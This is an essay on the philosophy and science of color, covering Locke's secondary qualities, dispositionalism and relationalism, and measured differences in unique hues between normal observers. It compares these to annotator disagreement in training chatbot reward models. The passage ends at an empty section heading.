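# Color and the Variation Between Perceivers: Realism, Relationalism, and Quality Relative to a Rater

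## One chip, two observers; one answer, two raters

The problem of color realism is whether objects have the colors they appear to have, and what those colors are. Byrne and Hilbert (2003) illustrate it with a tomato in *Color realism and color science*. In good light, the tomato appears to anyone with normal color vision to have a distinctive property, which strawberries and cherries also appear to have and which English speakers call "red". Philosophers and color scientists disagree about whether the tomato really has this property, and about whether the property is a way of reflecting light, a power to cause sensations, or something else. Byrne and Hilbert estimate that the most popular opinion among color scientists may well be that tomatoes have no color.

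Much of the dispute is about cases in which two people with good eyes see different colors in one thing. Byrne and Hilbert use an example from the philosopher C. L. Hardin. He imagines the Munsell Company's finely graded color chips, from blue-green to green, spread out at random. You look at them one by one on a dark gray background in north daylight and pick the chip that looks *unique green*, which is green with no trace of blue or yellow. Your colleague may well pick a different chip. The other unique hues are the red, yellow and blue that look equally free of any other hue.

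Hansen (2016), in *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation*, calls two such people Wy and Zed. Suppose that one chip looks unique green to Zed, but Wy, at the same window and in the same light, sees a little yellow in it. Both are normal observers, which means only that they pass the standard tests for color vision, such as the Farnsworth-Munsell 100-Hue Test. Both judge carefully and understand the word "green". In an actual experiment that Hansen discusses, 50 normal observers differed so much that, as the philosopher Ned Block put it, most of them would see at least a slight blue or yellow in any chip that one of them found unique green.

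People who train chatbots meet a case that looks similar. A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply takes 356 words to work through a numbered list of considerations, beginning with style. Another takes 53 words to say that it depends on personal preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang, et al., 2024) gives this pair as an example of human annotators disagreeing about how long an answer should be. Now suppose that two users rate the long reply by itself. One has never bought jewelry and gives it five points out of five, while the other wanted a quick answer and gives it two. Suppose also that both have read and understood the reply, and that it contains no errors.

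The scores are invented, but annotators do disagree. Zhang and colleagues examined two large collections of human judgments and found that annotators disagreed on 39 percent of the pairs in one and 24 percent in the other, after setting aside pairs on which everyone's preference was slight or absent. They attributed most of the disagreement to taste and vague requests, and comparatively little to annotators' mistakes. They reached that conclusion by sorting samples by hand, so the exact proportions deserve some caution.

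### How color vision works

A surface absorbs some of the light that falls on it and reflects the rest. The proportions it reflects at each wavelength in the visible spectrum make up its *reflectance*. A green chip might reflect half of the light that reaches it at 520 nanometers and a twentieth at 650. The light that enters the eye also depends on the light source, because at each wavelength it is the light available multiplied by the proportion reflected. If the chip is moved from a window to a room lit by an incandescent bulb, which is weak in short wavelengths, the light entering the eye changes a good deal, but the chip's reflectance does not change and it still looks much the same color. This rough stability, called *color constancy*, is one reason why philosophers who hope to find colors among the physical properties of objects look to reflectance rather than to the light itself.

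In the retina, the light reaches three kinds of cone, L, M and S, whose pigments are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. A cone's output depends only on how fast its pigment absorbs photons. *Sex and vision II* explains that all information about a photon's wavelength is lost once the pigment absorbs it, so a weak light near the cone's peak sensitivity can have exactly the same effect as a strong light far from it. The nervous system can recover information about wavelength only by comparing the outputs of different kinds of cone.

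In the textbook model of that comparison, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color Science*, the visual system computes two differences. L − M is the red-green signal, which yields a red response above zero and a green one below. (L + M) − S is the yellow-blue signal, which yields a yellow response above zero and a blue one below. The sum L + M carries lightness. This model explains why there are bluish reds and yellowish reds but no greenish reds, since L − M cannot be above and below zero at once. It also explains the unique hues. A thing looks unique green when L − M is negative and the yellow-blue signal is zero. When neither signal is zero, the result is a *binary hue*, such as orange or purple, which always looks like a mixture. Every shade of orange, for example, looks partly red and partly yellow.

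Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chip produces cone outputs of L = 40, M = 60 and S = 100 in Zed. Then L − M = −20, which is green, and (L + M) − S = 0, which is neither yellow nor blue, so Zed sees unique green. The lens and the pigment over the center of the retina both filter out short-wavelength light before it reaches the cones, and their density varies from person to person. If Wy's are denser than Zed's and reduce S to 90 without changing L or M, the yellow-blue signal rises to +10 and the chip looks slightly yellowish to Wy.

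Two healthy visual systems *could* differ over one chip in this way, but this may not be the usual reason they differ. Emery and Webster (2019), in *Individual differences and their implications for color perception*, point out that the visual system compensates for much of its own filtering. Lenses yellow with age, for example, yet the stimulus a person sees as a given hue hardly changes. Some studies have linked unique green to pigment density, but researchers have more often struggled to trace a person's unique hues to the sensitivity of that person's eyes. The textbook model is also a simplification. The retina does contain cells with opponent responses, but *Sex and vision II* notes that the points at which their excitation and inhibition cancel do not coincide with the unique hues, so the brain must process their signals further before anyone sees a pure green. The variation itself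 is better established than any explanation of it. When 26 observers described colors in proportions of red, green, blue and yellow, the differences between people consistently exceeded the scatter in each person's own answers.

A surface's reflectance, measured every ten nanometers from 400 to 700, consists of 31 numbers, but the eye reduces the light from the surface to three cone outputs. Two surfaces with quite different reflectances can therefore produce the same three outputs and match perfectly. Such surfaces are called *metamers*. They are metamers under a particular light and for a particular observer. The match may fail under a different lamp, and a pair that Zed cannot tell apart may look different to Wy, whose pigments differ from Zed's. There is some reason to think that metamers are rare among natural objects, though modern color technology produces many near-matches of this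 sort. Metamers are awkward for the view that a shade of green simply is a certain reflectance, because the two surfaces look exactly the same green but have different reflectances, and physics alone gives no reason to class them together.

### How developers train a reward model

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to fit chatbots to what people want. They collect human judgments of a language model's answers, then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgments as scores. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model stands in for human raters, who could never read the millions of answers the procedure generates.

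The judgments are mostly comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt *x* and two answers, *y1* and *y2*, and marks the better one. To get from comparisons to scores, developers most often rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2))

Here r(x,y) is the score, or reward, of answer *y* to prompt *x*, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the long necklace reply a score of 2 and the short one a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose the long reply about 73 times in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading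 the raw score as an absolute measure of how good an answer is.

Developers train the reward model to predict the annotators' choices. For each comparison, they compute a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is about 0.31 if the annotator chose the long reply and about 1.31 if the annotator chose the short one. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over all the comparisons.

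The formula includes a prompt and two answers but not who is judging them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "no annotator effects" among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model and adds that the assumptions often fail in practice. The formula can still partly reflect disagreement. If four annotators compare the necklace replies and three choose the long one, the best-fitting difference in score is ln 3, or about 1.1, and the predicted probability is 0.75, which matches the share who chose it. But that 0.75 doesn't show whether one annotator in four consistently prefers short answers or all four prefer long ones and each makes a mistake a quarter of the time.

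In practice, much of the disagreement disappears before training starts. Zhang and colleagues describe it as standard to reduce several annotators' labels to the majority's choice, so a three-to-one split becomes a win for the long reply. Even when they trained reward models on every individual label, the models favored one answer about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where the annotators agreed.

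A more recent test, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), contains 2,830 pairs of answers, each pair addressed to one user with known requirements. The answers in a pair differed mainly in how well they suited that user. Human checkers scored both high for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but on the user's own requirements the preferred answers averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5. The strongest model in the main comparison picked the answer that suited the user in at most 75.94 percent of cases in any subject area. It received the question and the answers but nothing about the user, because standard reward models learn from prompts and answers alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that it still beat chance because what one user requires partly overlaps with what most people like. The rejected answers also scored a few tenths of a point lower on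 general quality, which may have helped. Some developers now add the user as a further input to the reward model, and whether they should depends on what they take quality to be.

### Who is wrong?

Judgments of color can take the same comparative form. In Hansen's example, Wy and Zed look at two lights, of 500 and 510 nanometers. Wy finds unique green at 500 and says the 500 light is greener, while Zed finds it at 510 and says the opposite. If they disagreed about which of two people is taller, one of them would have to be mistaken, but it is much less obvious that this is true of "greener". If we fit a Bradley-Terry model to one comparison from each, the best-fitting scores for the two lights are equal, which makes them equally green even though neither Wy nor Zed thinks they are.

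Measurement does not obviously help. People who disagree about a shape can check it independently, by touch or with a ruler. But Wy and Zed can accept a precise measurement of the chip's reflectance and still disagree about whether the chip has any yellow in it. Byrne and Hilbert, who believe that colors are physical properties of objects, grant that no independent test exists here. They say the best evidence that a chip has a certain color is that most normal observers see it that way, and no chip looks unique green to most of them. The two users of the chatbot are in much the same position. They can agree that the reply has 356 words and that every sentence in it is true, and one of them will still think it is a poor answer.

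The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke used the term *secondary quality* for an object's power to produce a certain kind of experience in a perceiver through the size, shape and motion of the object's parts. If green is a secondary quality, the chip is green because it tends to look green to certain perceivers in certain conditions. Similarly, one might think of a good answer as one that tends to satisfy certain readers.

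It seems that no chip can be both wholly free of yellow and slightly yellowish. Perhaps Wy or Zed sees the chip wrongly, even if nobody can find out which. Perhaps both do, because the chip has no color. Or perhaps they only appear to contradict each other. Developers face the same choice over the necklace reply, with practical consequences. If one of the users has misjudged it, pooling many judgments may be a sensible way to reduce the error. If neither has, a score that depends only on the prompt and the answer leaves out something that affects the answer's quality.

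## Locke's powers and the question of whose experience counts

Locke set out his account of secondary qualities in Book II, chapter 8 of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). He begins by distinguishing ideas from qualities. An *idea* is whatever the mind perceives in itself, such as the whiteness you experience when you look at a snowball. A *quality* is an object's power to produce such an idea. A snowball has the power to produce the ideas of white, cold and round, and Locke thinks only the idea of round resembles anything in the snow.

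Locke's reason comes from physics. The "corpuscularian hypothesis" attracted him, which Bennett (2001), in *Two chapters on Issues in Empiricism*, describes as the idea that we can explain the whole physical world by how small particles fit together and move. *Primary qualities* are the ones such explanations need: solidity, extension, shape, number, and motion or rest. If you divide a grain of wheat until the pieces are too small to see, each piece still has all of them. *Locke's Treatment of Primary and Secondary Qualities* finds Locke's model in the reasoning of seventeenth-century locksmiths and watchmakers, who used primary qualities to explain how their machines worked.

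Colors, sounds, tastes and smells are secondary qualities, which Locke calls "nothing in the objects themselves, but powers". A violet gives us the ideas of a blue color and a sweet scent when particles from it strike our sense organs. Our idea of a round thing resembles the thing, he says, but our idea of blue resembles nothing in the violet. He compares the warmth of a fire with the pain it causes when we come too close, which everyone agrees is not in the fire. Since the fire produces both in the same way, Locke sees no reason to say that the warmth is in the fire.

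One of Locke's examples is porphyry, a hard stone with red and white patches. Its colors vanish when the light is blocked, he says, and come back when the light does. Nobody supposes that the light has altered the stone, so Locke concludes that redness and whiteness were never in it. He thinks the stone has only a texture, day and night, with the power to produce the ideas of red and white when light rebounds from it. This proves less than he wanted, because although we need light to see a color, the color may not depend on light, or on us. Byrne and Hilbert make the point with a thermostat, which can detect that a room is below 65 degrees Fahrenheit only if someone has set the dial correctly, even though the temperature of the room doesn't depend on the dial.

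If you pound an almond, its clear white turns dirty and its sweet taste turns oily. A pestle can change only the almond's texture, so the color and the taste must depend on texture. That seems right, but we would expect the same result if whiteness simply were a certain texture, which the almond had whether or not anyone could see it.

Locke's closest example to Wy and Zed is a basin of water that feels cold to one hand and warm to the other. He says this would be impossible if both ideas were really in the water, since the same water cannot be hot and cold at once. He suggests that warmth in a hand is a motion of its smallest particles. If the water's particles move faster than those in one hand and slower than those in the other, the water will speed up the motion in the first hand and slow it in the second. He adds that shape never varies in this way, since nothing feels like a square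 to one hand and a globe to the other. We could measure a single temperature for the water with a thermometer, but we could not use it to decide which hand was right, and few people would think that either was wrong.

### Did Locke hold the Lockean view?

Philosophers usually credit Locke with *dispositionalism*, the view that a color is a power, or disposition, to produce certain experiences in certain perceivers under certain conditions. A thing can have a disposition without showing it, as a vase is fragile even when nothing is breaking it. If red is a disposition, porphyry should stay red at night, but Locke writes that it "has no colour in the dark".

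Rockwood (2021), in *Secondary Qualities as Dispositions*, defends the usual reading against several scholars who take that remark literally. Matthew Stuart, Samuel Rickless and Robert Pasnau hold that, for Locke, an object has a color only while someone perceives it. Edwin Curley and E. J. Lowe think that he was a dispositionalist who did not stick to his own view. Rockwood replies that Locke immediately explains "vanish" to mean that the stone no longer produces those ideas in us, and that Locke also says the stone keeps its texture and its power in the dark.

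Rockwood's best evidence concerns gold. Locke counts yellow among the qualities a thing must have to be called gold, so if yellow disappears in the dark, a gold ring in a closed drawer is not gold. Stuart accepts this consequence. But Locke also requires gold to be malleable and to survive fire without being consumed. Gold can exercise the first power only when solid and the second only when molten. If it had these powers only while exercising them, it could never have both at once, and so nothing could be gold.

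Stuart's other argument is about variation. Snow looks white at noon and pink at sunset. Locke says that all our simple ideas, including those of colors, agree with the reality of things, and Stuart infers that the snow must really be both white and pink. Rockwood answers that Locke makes white part of our idea of snow and calls yellow a power in gold to produce that idea in us "when placed in a due light". So on Stuart's reading no color experience is mistaken, while on Rockwood's the experience of normal observers in good light sets the standard. Rockwood seems to be right about gold, but the phrase about due light doesn't give him a standard observer. It specifies the light but describes the perceivers only as "us", which includes both Wy and Zed.

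Scholars also disagree about what sort of thing a Lockean power is. Walter Ott argues that Locke reduced powers to relations. Jolley, in *Locke and the Notion of Power*, objects that secondary qualities would then be "ideal", which Locke denies. Byrne and Hilbert, in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, think Locke was arguably an eliminativist, someone who believes no physical object is colored. They examine the modern view on its merits rather than Locke's own.

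### Disposed to look red to whom?

A common version of the modern view is this:

x is red if and only if x is disposed to look red to normal perceivers in standard conditions.

The formula has two open parameters, the perceivers and the conditions. Until someone fills them in, it doesn't settle which things are red.

The conditions matter because a white patch under a small green spotlight looks green to people with normal color vision, and a green car in an underground garage may look gray to them. Specifying daylight would exclude both cases, but even in daylight a brown object looks orange or yellow when seen through a narrow tube that hides its surroundings. Since surroundings can change the color we see, the standard conditions must specify them too.

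The perceivers are harder to specify. If they are the people who pass the standard tests, the formula works for green, since such people agree that a cucumber looks green. It fails for unique green because no chip looks unique green to all of them. The formula therefore implies that no chip is unique green, although some are bluish green and others yellowish green. Byrne and Hilbert (2017), in *Color Relationalism and Relativism*, call this consequence bizarre, and credit the philosopher Berit Brogaard with showing that it refutes any theory that defines colors by how things look to normal perceivers. One could instead specify a single person, in which case the chip is unique green if that person is Zed but not if it is Wy.

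Byrne and Hilbert admit they can't rule out that some especially well-calibrated kind of perceiver sees every color correctly under some revealing light, and that dispositionalism would then be technically true. But we would have to discover who those perceivers were, whereas dispositionalists usually claim to know that their theory is true by reflecting on ordinary color experience.

Colin McGinn argued that the need to specify perceivers makes colors relative. In *The Subjective View* (1983), he imagines Martians who can tell colors apart as finely as we can, but to whom the things that look red to us systematically look green. He says there is "no choosing" between the two groups in deciding whose experience determines the colors of things. When we call a tomato red and the Martians call it green, the two groups do not really disagree, because each is describing how the tomato looks to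 its own members. The tomato is red with respect to us and green with respect to them. McGinn presents this relativity as a consequence of the claim that colors are dispositions.

Byrne and Hilbert reply that this doesn't establish *relationalism*, the view that nothing is simply red and that things are red only for some perceiver or other. On that view, being red is like being poisonous. Nothing is simply poisonous, and a bush that is poisonous to humans may be harmless to deer. But suppose that redness is a single property, the disposition to look red to humans. This property involves humans, much as being a sibling involves another person, yet a tomato simply has it, just as a woman with a brother is simply a sibling. The arrival of Martians wouldn't change this. If they used "green" for the disposition to look green to humans, and applied it to tomatoes, they would be wrong. So the question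 "disposed to look red to whom?" suggests that redness is a relation to perceivers, but not that there is a different redness for each kind of perceiver.

This objection seems logically correct. But McGinn's example also includes the claim that nothing favors our experience over the Martians', and his argument depends mostly on that claim. The argument from variation between normal observers depends on it too. A dispositionalist is free to specify humans but should be able to say why. The fact that we are the ones using the word "red" may explain what we mean by it, but it's a poor reason to think that our eyes are better than the Martians'.

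McGinn has since come to doubt that the power belongs to the object at all. *Colors and Powers* considers objects with only two properties in a world of minds that can perceive a thousand. McGinn thinks it would be bizarre to say that these objects have the power to produce all those sensations, when they have only the weak power to interact with minds that have the power to perceive the full range. If ordinary colors are like this, an object's color depends more on the choice of perceivers than on anything in the object.

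### What "looks red" means

The formula uses the word "red" on both sides, which is a serious fault if it is meant as a definition. Someone who did not know what redness was could not learn it from being told that red things are disposed to look red. As the philosopher Christopher Peacocke pointed out, we understand "looks red" partly by understanding "red".

Dispositionalists can stop claiming to offer a definition and say only that redness and the disposition to look red are the same property. Such a statement can be circular and still informative. "Squareness is the disposition to look square" has the same form, and it is hardly trivial, since most philosophers think it is false.

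Paul Boghossian and David Velleman argued that the circle is still vicious. Suppose Griffin sees a fire truck as red. If red is the disposition to look red, he must see the truck as disposed to look red. But then he must see it as disposed to look disposed to look red, and so on forever, so he never sees a color. Byrne and Hilbert reply that if the two properties are identical, every step in the series describes the same perception. If the butler is the murderer, anyone who sees the butler sees the murderer, without having to see him *as* a murderer. Likewise, Griffin only has to see the truck's redness. This reply works as long as dispositionalists don't also claim that colors look like dispositions. Boghossian and Velleman deny that they look that way, and McGinn came to agree. By 1996 he had given up the view that colors are dispositions, and said only that a thing necessarily has a color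 whenever it has the matching disposition.

Other dispositionalists avoid the circle by describing the experience without color words. They might say that a blueberry is blue because it causes a distinctive kind of sensation, called blue*, which is not itself blue. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined leaves with patches that hurt us when we touch them, and suggested we would speak of "pain-patches" as we now speak of red patches. A dispositional account of such leaves is clearly right, and stinging nettles are nearly a real example.

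Byrne and Hilbert think color differs from pain. If you feel a sting with your hand in your pocket and then find only a piece of fluff there, you don't conclude that the fluff felt painful. But if you look into your pocket and seem to see something red, you can ask whether that thing is really red. You don't notice a separate red* sensation in your eyes or head the way you notice the sting in your hand. This matches how most people would describe seeing. If Byrne and Hilbert are right, the dispositionalist has no color-free name for the experience and is left with the circular formula.

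Relationalists have a version of the same problem. If nothing is simply poisonous, we can't explain "poisonous to Brandy" as "looks poisonous to Brandy", because the "poisonous" in the explanation must also mean poisonous to someone. We can instead say that a plant is poisonous to Brandy if eating it makes Brandy sick. Byrne and Hilbert challenge relationalists to give an equally independent explanation of "red to Brandy". Jonathan Cohen, who gives the most thorough defense of relationalism, appeals to the experience of red that an object causes, but Byrne and Hilbert do not think this is independent enough.

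### When the perceivers change

A dispositionalist who takes normal human beings as the relevant perceivers must still say which generation. One option is to fix the perceivers as the people who exist now, with the eyes and brains they actually have. Another is to let the perceivers change, so that a thing's color at any time depends on how it would look to whoever is normal at that time.

Suppose a mutation spreads through the population so that, in three hundred years, ripe tomatoes look to everyone the way cucumbers look to us, and cucumbers look the way tomatoes do to us. The plants and their reflectances have not changed. If the perceivers who determine color are whoever is alive at the time, then tomatoes will have turned green. It would also follow that we could turn every tomato green just by altering people's brains, which is hard to believe.

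If we fix the perceivers as the people of today, tomatoes stay red, but everyone alive in three hundred years wrongly sees them as green, even in the best light and with eyes that distinguish ripe fruit from unripe as well as ours do. Our descendants are then in the same position as McGinn's Martians. They could adopt the same formula, with "now" referring to their own time. Their statement that tomatoes are green would then be as true as our statement that tomatoes are red, because their color words would stand for different dispositions. Fixing the perceivers keeps tomatoes from changing color, but it doesn't show that our generation is the right one to fix.

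The two options also differ about a world with no perceivers. Locke wrote that without "fit organs" to receive the impressions of fire, there would be no more light or heat in the world than pain. We should expect this if colors depend on whoever happens to exist. If the perceivers are fixed, a ruby in an empty world is still red, since it would still look red to people like us. Rockwood's reading of Locke allows for this, because he reads Locke as saying that light and heat would exist only as powers in such a world.

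A developer who defines a good answer as one that typical raters would like faces the same choice. The raters could be the people who supplied the training data or the people using the chatbot this year. Suppose people come to prefer shorter replies. The 356-word reply about necklaces is now a worse answer if the raters are this year's users, though its text is the same. If the raters are the people who supplied the training data, the reply is as good as it was, and this year's users are wrong to rate it lower.

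### Why not shape?

George Berkeley, a generation after Locke, argued that shapes depend on the mind just as much as colors do. Byrne and Hilbert do not believe this but draw a challenge from it. Green objects are disposed to look green, with a few qualifications, and square objects are disposed to look square. Hardly anyone concludes that squareness *is* a disposition to look square. *Berkeley's challenge* is to explain why an account of color should mention perceivers when an account of shape should not. Byrne and Hilbert think that no dispositionalist has met it and dispositionalism is therefore unmotivated.

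Pointing out that people see colors differently will not meet the challenge, because people see shapes differently too. A round coin looks elliptical from one side of the table, and two people can disagree about whether a picture is hanging crooked.

A better answer is that we can describe shape without mentioning how anything looks. A square has four equal sides and four right angles, and a level will show whether the picture is crooked. Shape also explains much that has nothing to do with perceivers, such as why a ball rolls and why a key turns in one lock and not another. For green we have only a list of dissimilar reflectances, and Byrne and Hilbert concede that such a grouping is of no interest to any science that isn't concerned with how human perceivers react. The dispositionalist can then say that what all green surfaces have in common is that they look green to us, which is why an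 account of green has to mention us.

This reply partly meets the challenge, but perceivers might be needed only to pick out the group of reflectances. Byrne and Hilbert say that whether an object has a certain type of reflectance is a plain matter of fact, however odd the type, and that rubies would have had theirs even if humans had never evolved. We may need human eyes to find out which reflectances belong together, but it doesn't follow that being green consists in affecting human eyes.

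The reply also works better for green than for unique green. Normal observers classify nearly the same surfaces as green, but Wy and Zed disagree about which surfaces are unique green, so the dispositionalist would still have to say whose experience counts.

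## How much normal observers differ

Wy and Zed are invented, and the dispositionalist's trouble with unique green would matter less if real pairs like them were rare. Psychologists have measured the unique hues of people with normal color vision since the nineteenth century, and now have results from many hundreds of observers. These results give a fairly good idea of how much people differ, but are much less helpful in explaining why.

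### How to find someone's unique green

The most direct way to find an observer's unique hue is to adjust a light until it looks right. In a common version, a computer shows a yellow for about a quarter of a second and the observer has to answer "too red" or "too green". If the answer is "too red", the next yellow is slightly greener. The program continues until it finds the yellow that gets each answer half the time, and this counts as the observer's unique yellow. For unique green, the answers are "too blue" and "too yellow".

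Other experimenters lay out many colors and ask the observer to choose. The colors may be paper chips, as in Hardin's example, or patches on a screen. In *Warm versus cool colors and their relation to color perception* (2025), observers moved a pointer around a circle of hues until it reached, say, the yellow that was neither reddish nor greenish. The experimenters averaged eight attempts at each hue.

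Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson developed *hue cancellation* in the 1950s. Hanover College gives the example of a 485-nanometer light, which looks blue-green. The observer adds yellow light until the blue disappears and only green is left. The more yellow light this takes, the bluer the original light was. Mollon and Jordan (1997), in *On the Nature of Unique Hues*, point out that this is the same test applied to mixed lights, since the observer is still looking for a color with no blue or yellow in it.

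In *hue scaling*, observers describe colors instead of searching for one, for example by calling a turquoise 60 percent green and 40 percent blue. For *Variations in normal color vision. VI. Factors underlying individual differences* (2017), Emery, Volbrecht and colleagues had 26 people do this for 36 colors spaced evenly around a circle. The percentages had to add up to 100, and people were not allowed to report both red and green, or both blue and yellow, in the same color. A person's unique green is the color they would call 100 percent green.

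### How far apart people are

Block's remark about 50 normal observers refers to an experiment that Hurvich and colleagues published in 1968, and Hansen reproduces the table of results. Five observers located unique green at 490 nanometers, 11 at 500, 15 at 503, 12 at 507, five at 513 and two at 517. If you picked two of them at random, there would be about a 35 percent chance that their unique greens were at least ten nanometers apart, so pairs like Wy and Zed, who differ by ten, are common.

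The average for all 50 is about 503.6 nanometers, close to the most common value, but it doesn't represent people far from it. If one observer is at 490 and another at 517, their average is 503.5, which is 13.5 nanometers from each. People can ordinarily tell apart lights in this part of the spectrum that differ by only a few nanometers, so a light at 503.5 would look plainly yellowish to the first observer and bluish to the second.

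Kuehni's *Variability in Unique Hue Selection* (2004) compared ten experiments with nearly 600 observers in total. Six used spectral lights, two used paler colors on a monitor and two used chips. Chips generally produced narrower ranges than spectral lights, but unique green varied a great deal with both. Hansen takes from Kuehni ranges of 490 to 555 nanometers for unique green, 458 to 495 for unique blue and 544 to 594 for unique yellow. These ranges overlap, so a light of 492 nanometers could be pure green to one person and pure blue to another. But they are the extremes of a large pool from several experiments, and most pairs of people differ much less.

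Webster, Miyahara and colleagues (2000), in *Variations in normal color vision. II. Unique hues*, used moderately saturated colors on a monitor, which are more like the colors people see in daily life than spectral lights are. All the colors were equally bright and equally far from gray, so they formed a circle, and the experimenters could record each observer's choice of a unique hue as an angle. The unique reds of 51 observers covered about 20 degrees of the circle, while their unique greens covered more than 60. The spectral lights of corresponding hue ranged from 491 to 562 nanometers for green, 465 to 486 for blue and 570 to 580 for yellow.

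*Variations in normal color vision. IV. Binary hues and hue scaling* (Malkoc, Kay and Webster, 2005) tested 73 students on four binary hues (orange, purple, blue-green and yellow-green) as well as the unique hues. Some students chose as their best orange what others chose as their best red or yellow. The choices for unique green covered 43.9 degrees and those for unique blue 59.1. The students seemed to agree best about blue-green, which covered only 26.6 degrees, perhaps because people are surer where blue turns into green than which blue or green is pure.

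That last comparison depends on the scale, however. *Asymmetries in hue percepts and early cortical color coding* (2026) starts from the observation that perceived hue changes faster in some parts of the circle than in others, so a degree is not a fixed amount of visible difference. When Malkoc and colleagues converted their results to a scale designed to correct for this, blue-green varied slightly more than blue or green did. People differ about each hue, but it is harder to say which hue they differ about most.

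### Disagreement or inconsistency?

These ranges alone don't show that the differences between people last. If Zed chose 500 nanometers one day and 510 the next, the gap between Wy and Zed might be no greater than the gap between Zed's own two choices. Finding out requires testing the same people again. *No difference in variability of unique hue selections and binary hue selections* (Bosten and Lawrance-Owen, 2014) reports testing 50 people twice, three to ten days apart, with ten choices of each hue in each session. Webster and colleagues retested 31 of their observers, and Malkoc and colleagues retested all 73.

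All three report a retest correlation, which is 1 if people keep exactly the same positions relative to one another and 0 if results from the first session don't help predict those from the second.

| Unique hue | Webster and colleagues | Malkoc and colleagues | Bosten and Lawrance-Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Yellow | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Green | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
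| Blue | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Every figure is well above zero, so there are lasting differences between people. But many of the figures are modest, and the least reliable hue differs from study to study.

The retest correlation of 0.44 for green matters because unique green is the philosophers' favorite example. If each person's day-to-day scatter is random, this correlation means that lasting differences account for 44 percent of the variance between people. Removing the scatter therefore reduces the standard deviation between people from 12.6 degrees to about 8.4 for green, but only from 9.2 to about 8.6 for yellow. So in this experiment green's larger spread seems to have come mostly from inconsistency within individuals, although people still differed about green roughly as much as they did about yellow.

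Bosten and Lawrance-Owen compared variation within and between people more directly. A person's choice of green varied between sessions with a standard deviation of about 7 degrees, while the standard deviation between people was about 12 degrees. The figures for red were about 7.5 and 15.6, but for blue they were almost equal, at 4.4 and 4.6. As the researchers acknowledge, the comparison is imperfect because the spread between people always includes some of each person's variation between sessions.

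Malkoc and colleagues also analyzed the 21 most consistent students separately. Their retest correlation for green was 0.84. The variance between people fell by about half in this group, but their unique greens still covered 42.9 degrees. Simoncelli, Charkhtab Basim and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in focal colors and color naming*, asked 18 observers to choose pure and balanced hues and to name a wide range of colors. In both tasks, answers varied significantly more between people than within the same person. The study was small and was presented as a conference poster, but the 26 observers who scaled hues showed the same pattern.

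A few of these observers may not have had normal color vision. Most of the studies screened people with the Ishihara plates, numbers made of colored dots that a person has to read, and Bosten and Lawrance-Owen note that a small number of people with mild deficiencies pass. Undetected deficiencies can't account for much of the variation, though. Emery and colleagues screened their observers with the Cambridge Colour Test and a measure of sensitivity, and the hues still had an average standard deviation of 14 degrees.

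### What the eye contributes

Normal eyes differ in ways that should affect color vision. Asano, Fairchild and Blondé (2016), in *Individual Colorimetric Observer Model*, describe a normal observer by eight quantities: the density of the lens, the density of the pigment over the center of the retina, and the density and peak sensitivity of the pigment in each of the three kinds of cone. These quantities help predict which lights will look the same color to a given person.

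Part of the variation in peak sensitivity is genetic. Some people have the amino acid serine at position 180 of the L pigment's protein, and others have alanine, which moves the peak toward shorter wavelengths. The numbers of cones vary even more. Emery and Webster put the ratio of L to M cones in normal eyes at anywhere from 1:1 to 16:1.

On the textbook model, the ratio of L to M cones should affect unique yellow, the point where the L and M signals balance. Someone with many more L cones would have a stronger L signal, so the balance should come at a shorter wavelength, where each L cone responds less. Carol Cicerone proposed this in 1990, and Mollon and Jordan tested it. They measured how sensitive 50 young men were to long wavelengths compared with middle ones, a traditional index of the cone ratio, and found almost no correlation with unique yellow (0.066).

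They also tested women who carry a gene for red-green color blindness. A woman has two X chromosomes, but each of her cells uses only one of them, so some of a carrier's cones follow the defective gene. Depending on the gene, she should have too few working L cones or too few working M cones. Most of the women with too few L cones had clearly unusual results on the sensitivity test. Yet neither group of carriers differed significantly from other people in unique yellow.

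The L pigment gene did not explain unique yellow either. It affects how much red light people need to mix with green to match a yellow light. In 1884 the Dutch physician F. C. Donders reported that people who needed more red also saw unique yellow at a shorter wavelength. A 1937 study found no such relation, and in Mollon and Jordan's sample of 50 men the correlation between the two was 0.01.

The likely explanation is that the visual system corrects for differences in the cones much as it does for a yellowing lens. Such corrections occur even within a single eye. The pigment over the center of the retina thins out toward the sides, so more short-wavelength light reaches the cones there. *Colour appearance and compensation in the near periphery* compares the hues that nine observers chose when looking straight at a color with those they chose when it was 8 degrees to one side. Their choices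 hardly changed, even though the difference in pigment should have shifted them. Witzel and Gegenfurtner (2018) add that color vision recalibrates after cataract surgery and when people wear colored filters for a long time.

The correction may be incomplete for very small stimuli. *Local variations in L/M ratio influence the detection and color naming* (2025) reports that the ratio of L to M cones in a small area of the retina affects how well people detect tiny spots there and how they name the spots' colors. Whether this matters for larger and stronger stimuli is uncertain, but earlier experiments with large fields generally found that unique yellow did not depend on the cone ratio.

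All this helps explain how people with very different eyes can see much the same colors. But it makes the remaining variation more puzzling, since vision largely corrects for the most obvious causes. The cause may lie in how the nervous system processes the cones' signals, but Emery and Webster say researchers know much less about normal variation there. Surroundings might matter too. People from a forest and a desert could have adapted to different ranges of color, or learned different standards of pure green. The review *Do you see what I see?* calls the effect of visual environments paradoxical, because they both contribute to individual differences and counteract them. Webster and colleagues suggested in 2000 that people's "visual diets" might explain their unique hues, but nobody had yet tested this. In 2019, Emery and Webster still regarded the causes as unknown.

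### One cause or several?

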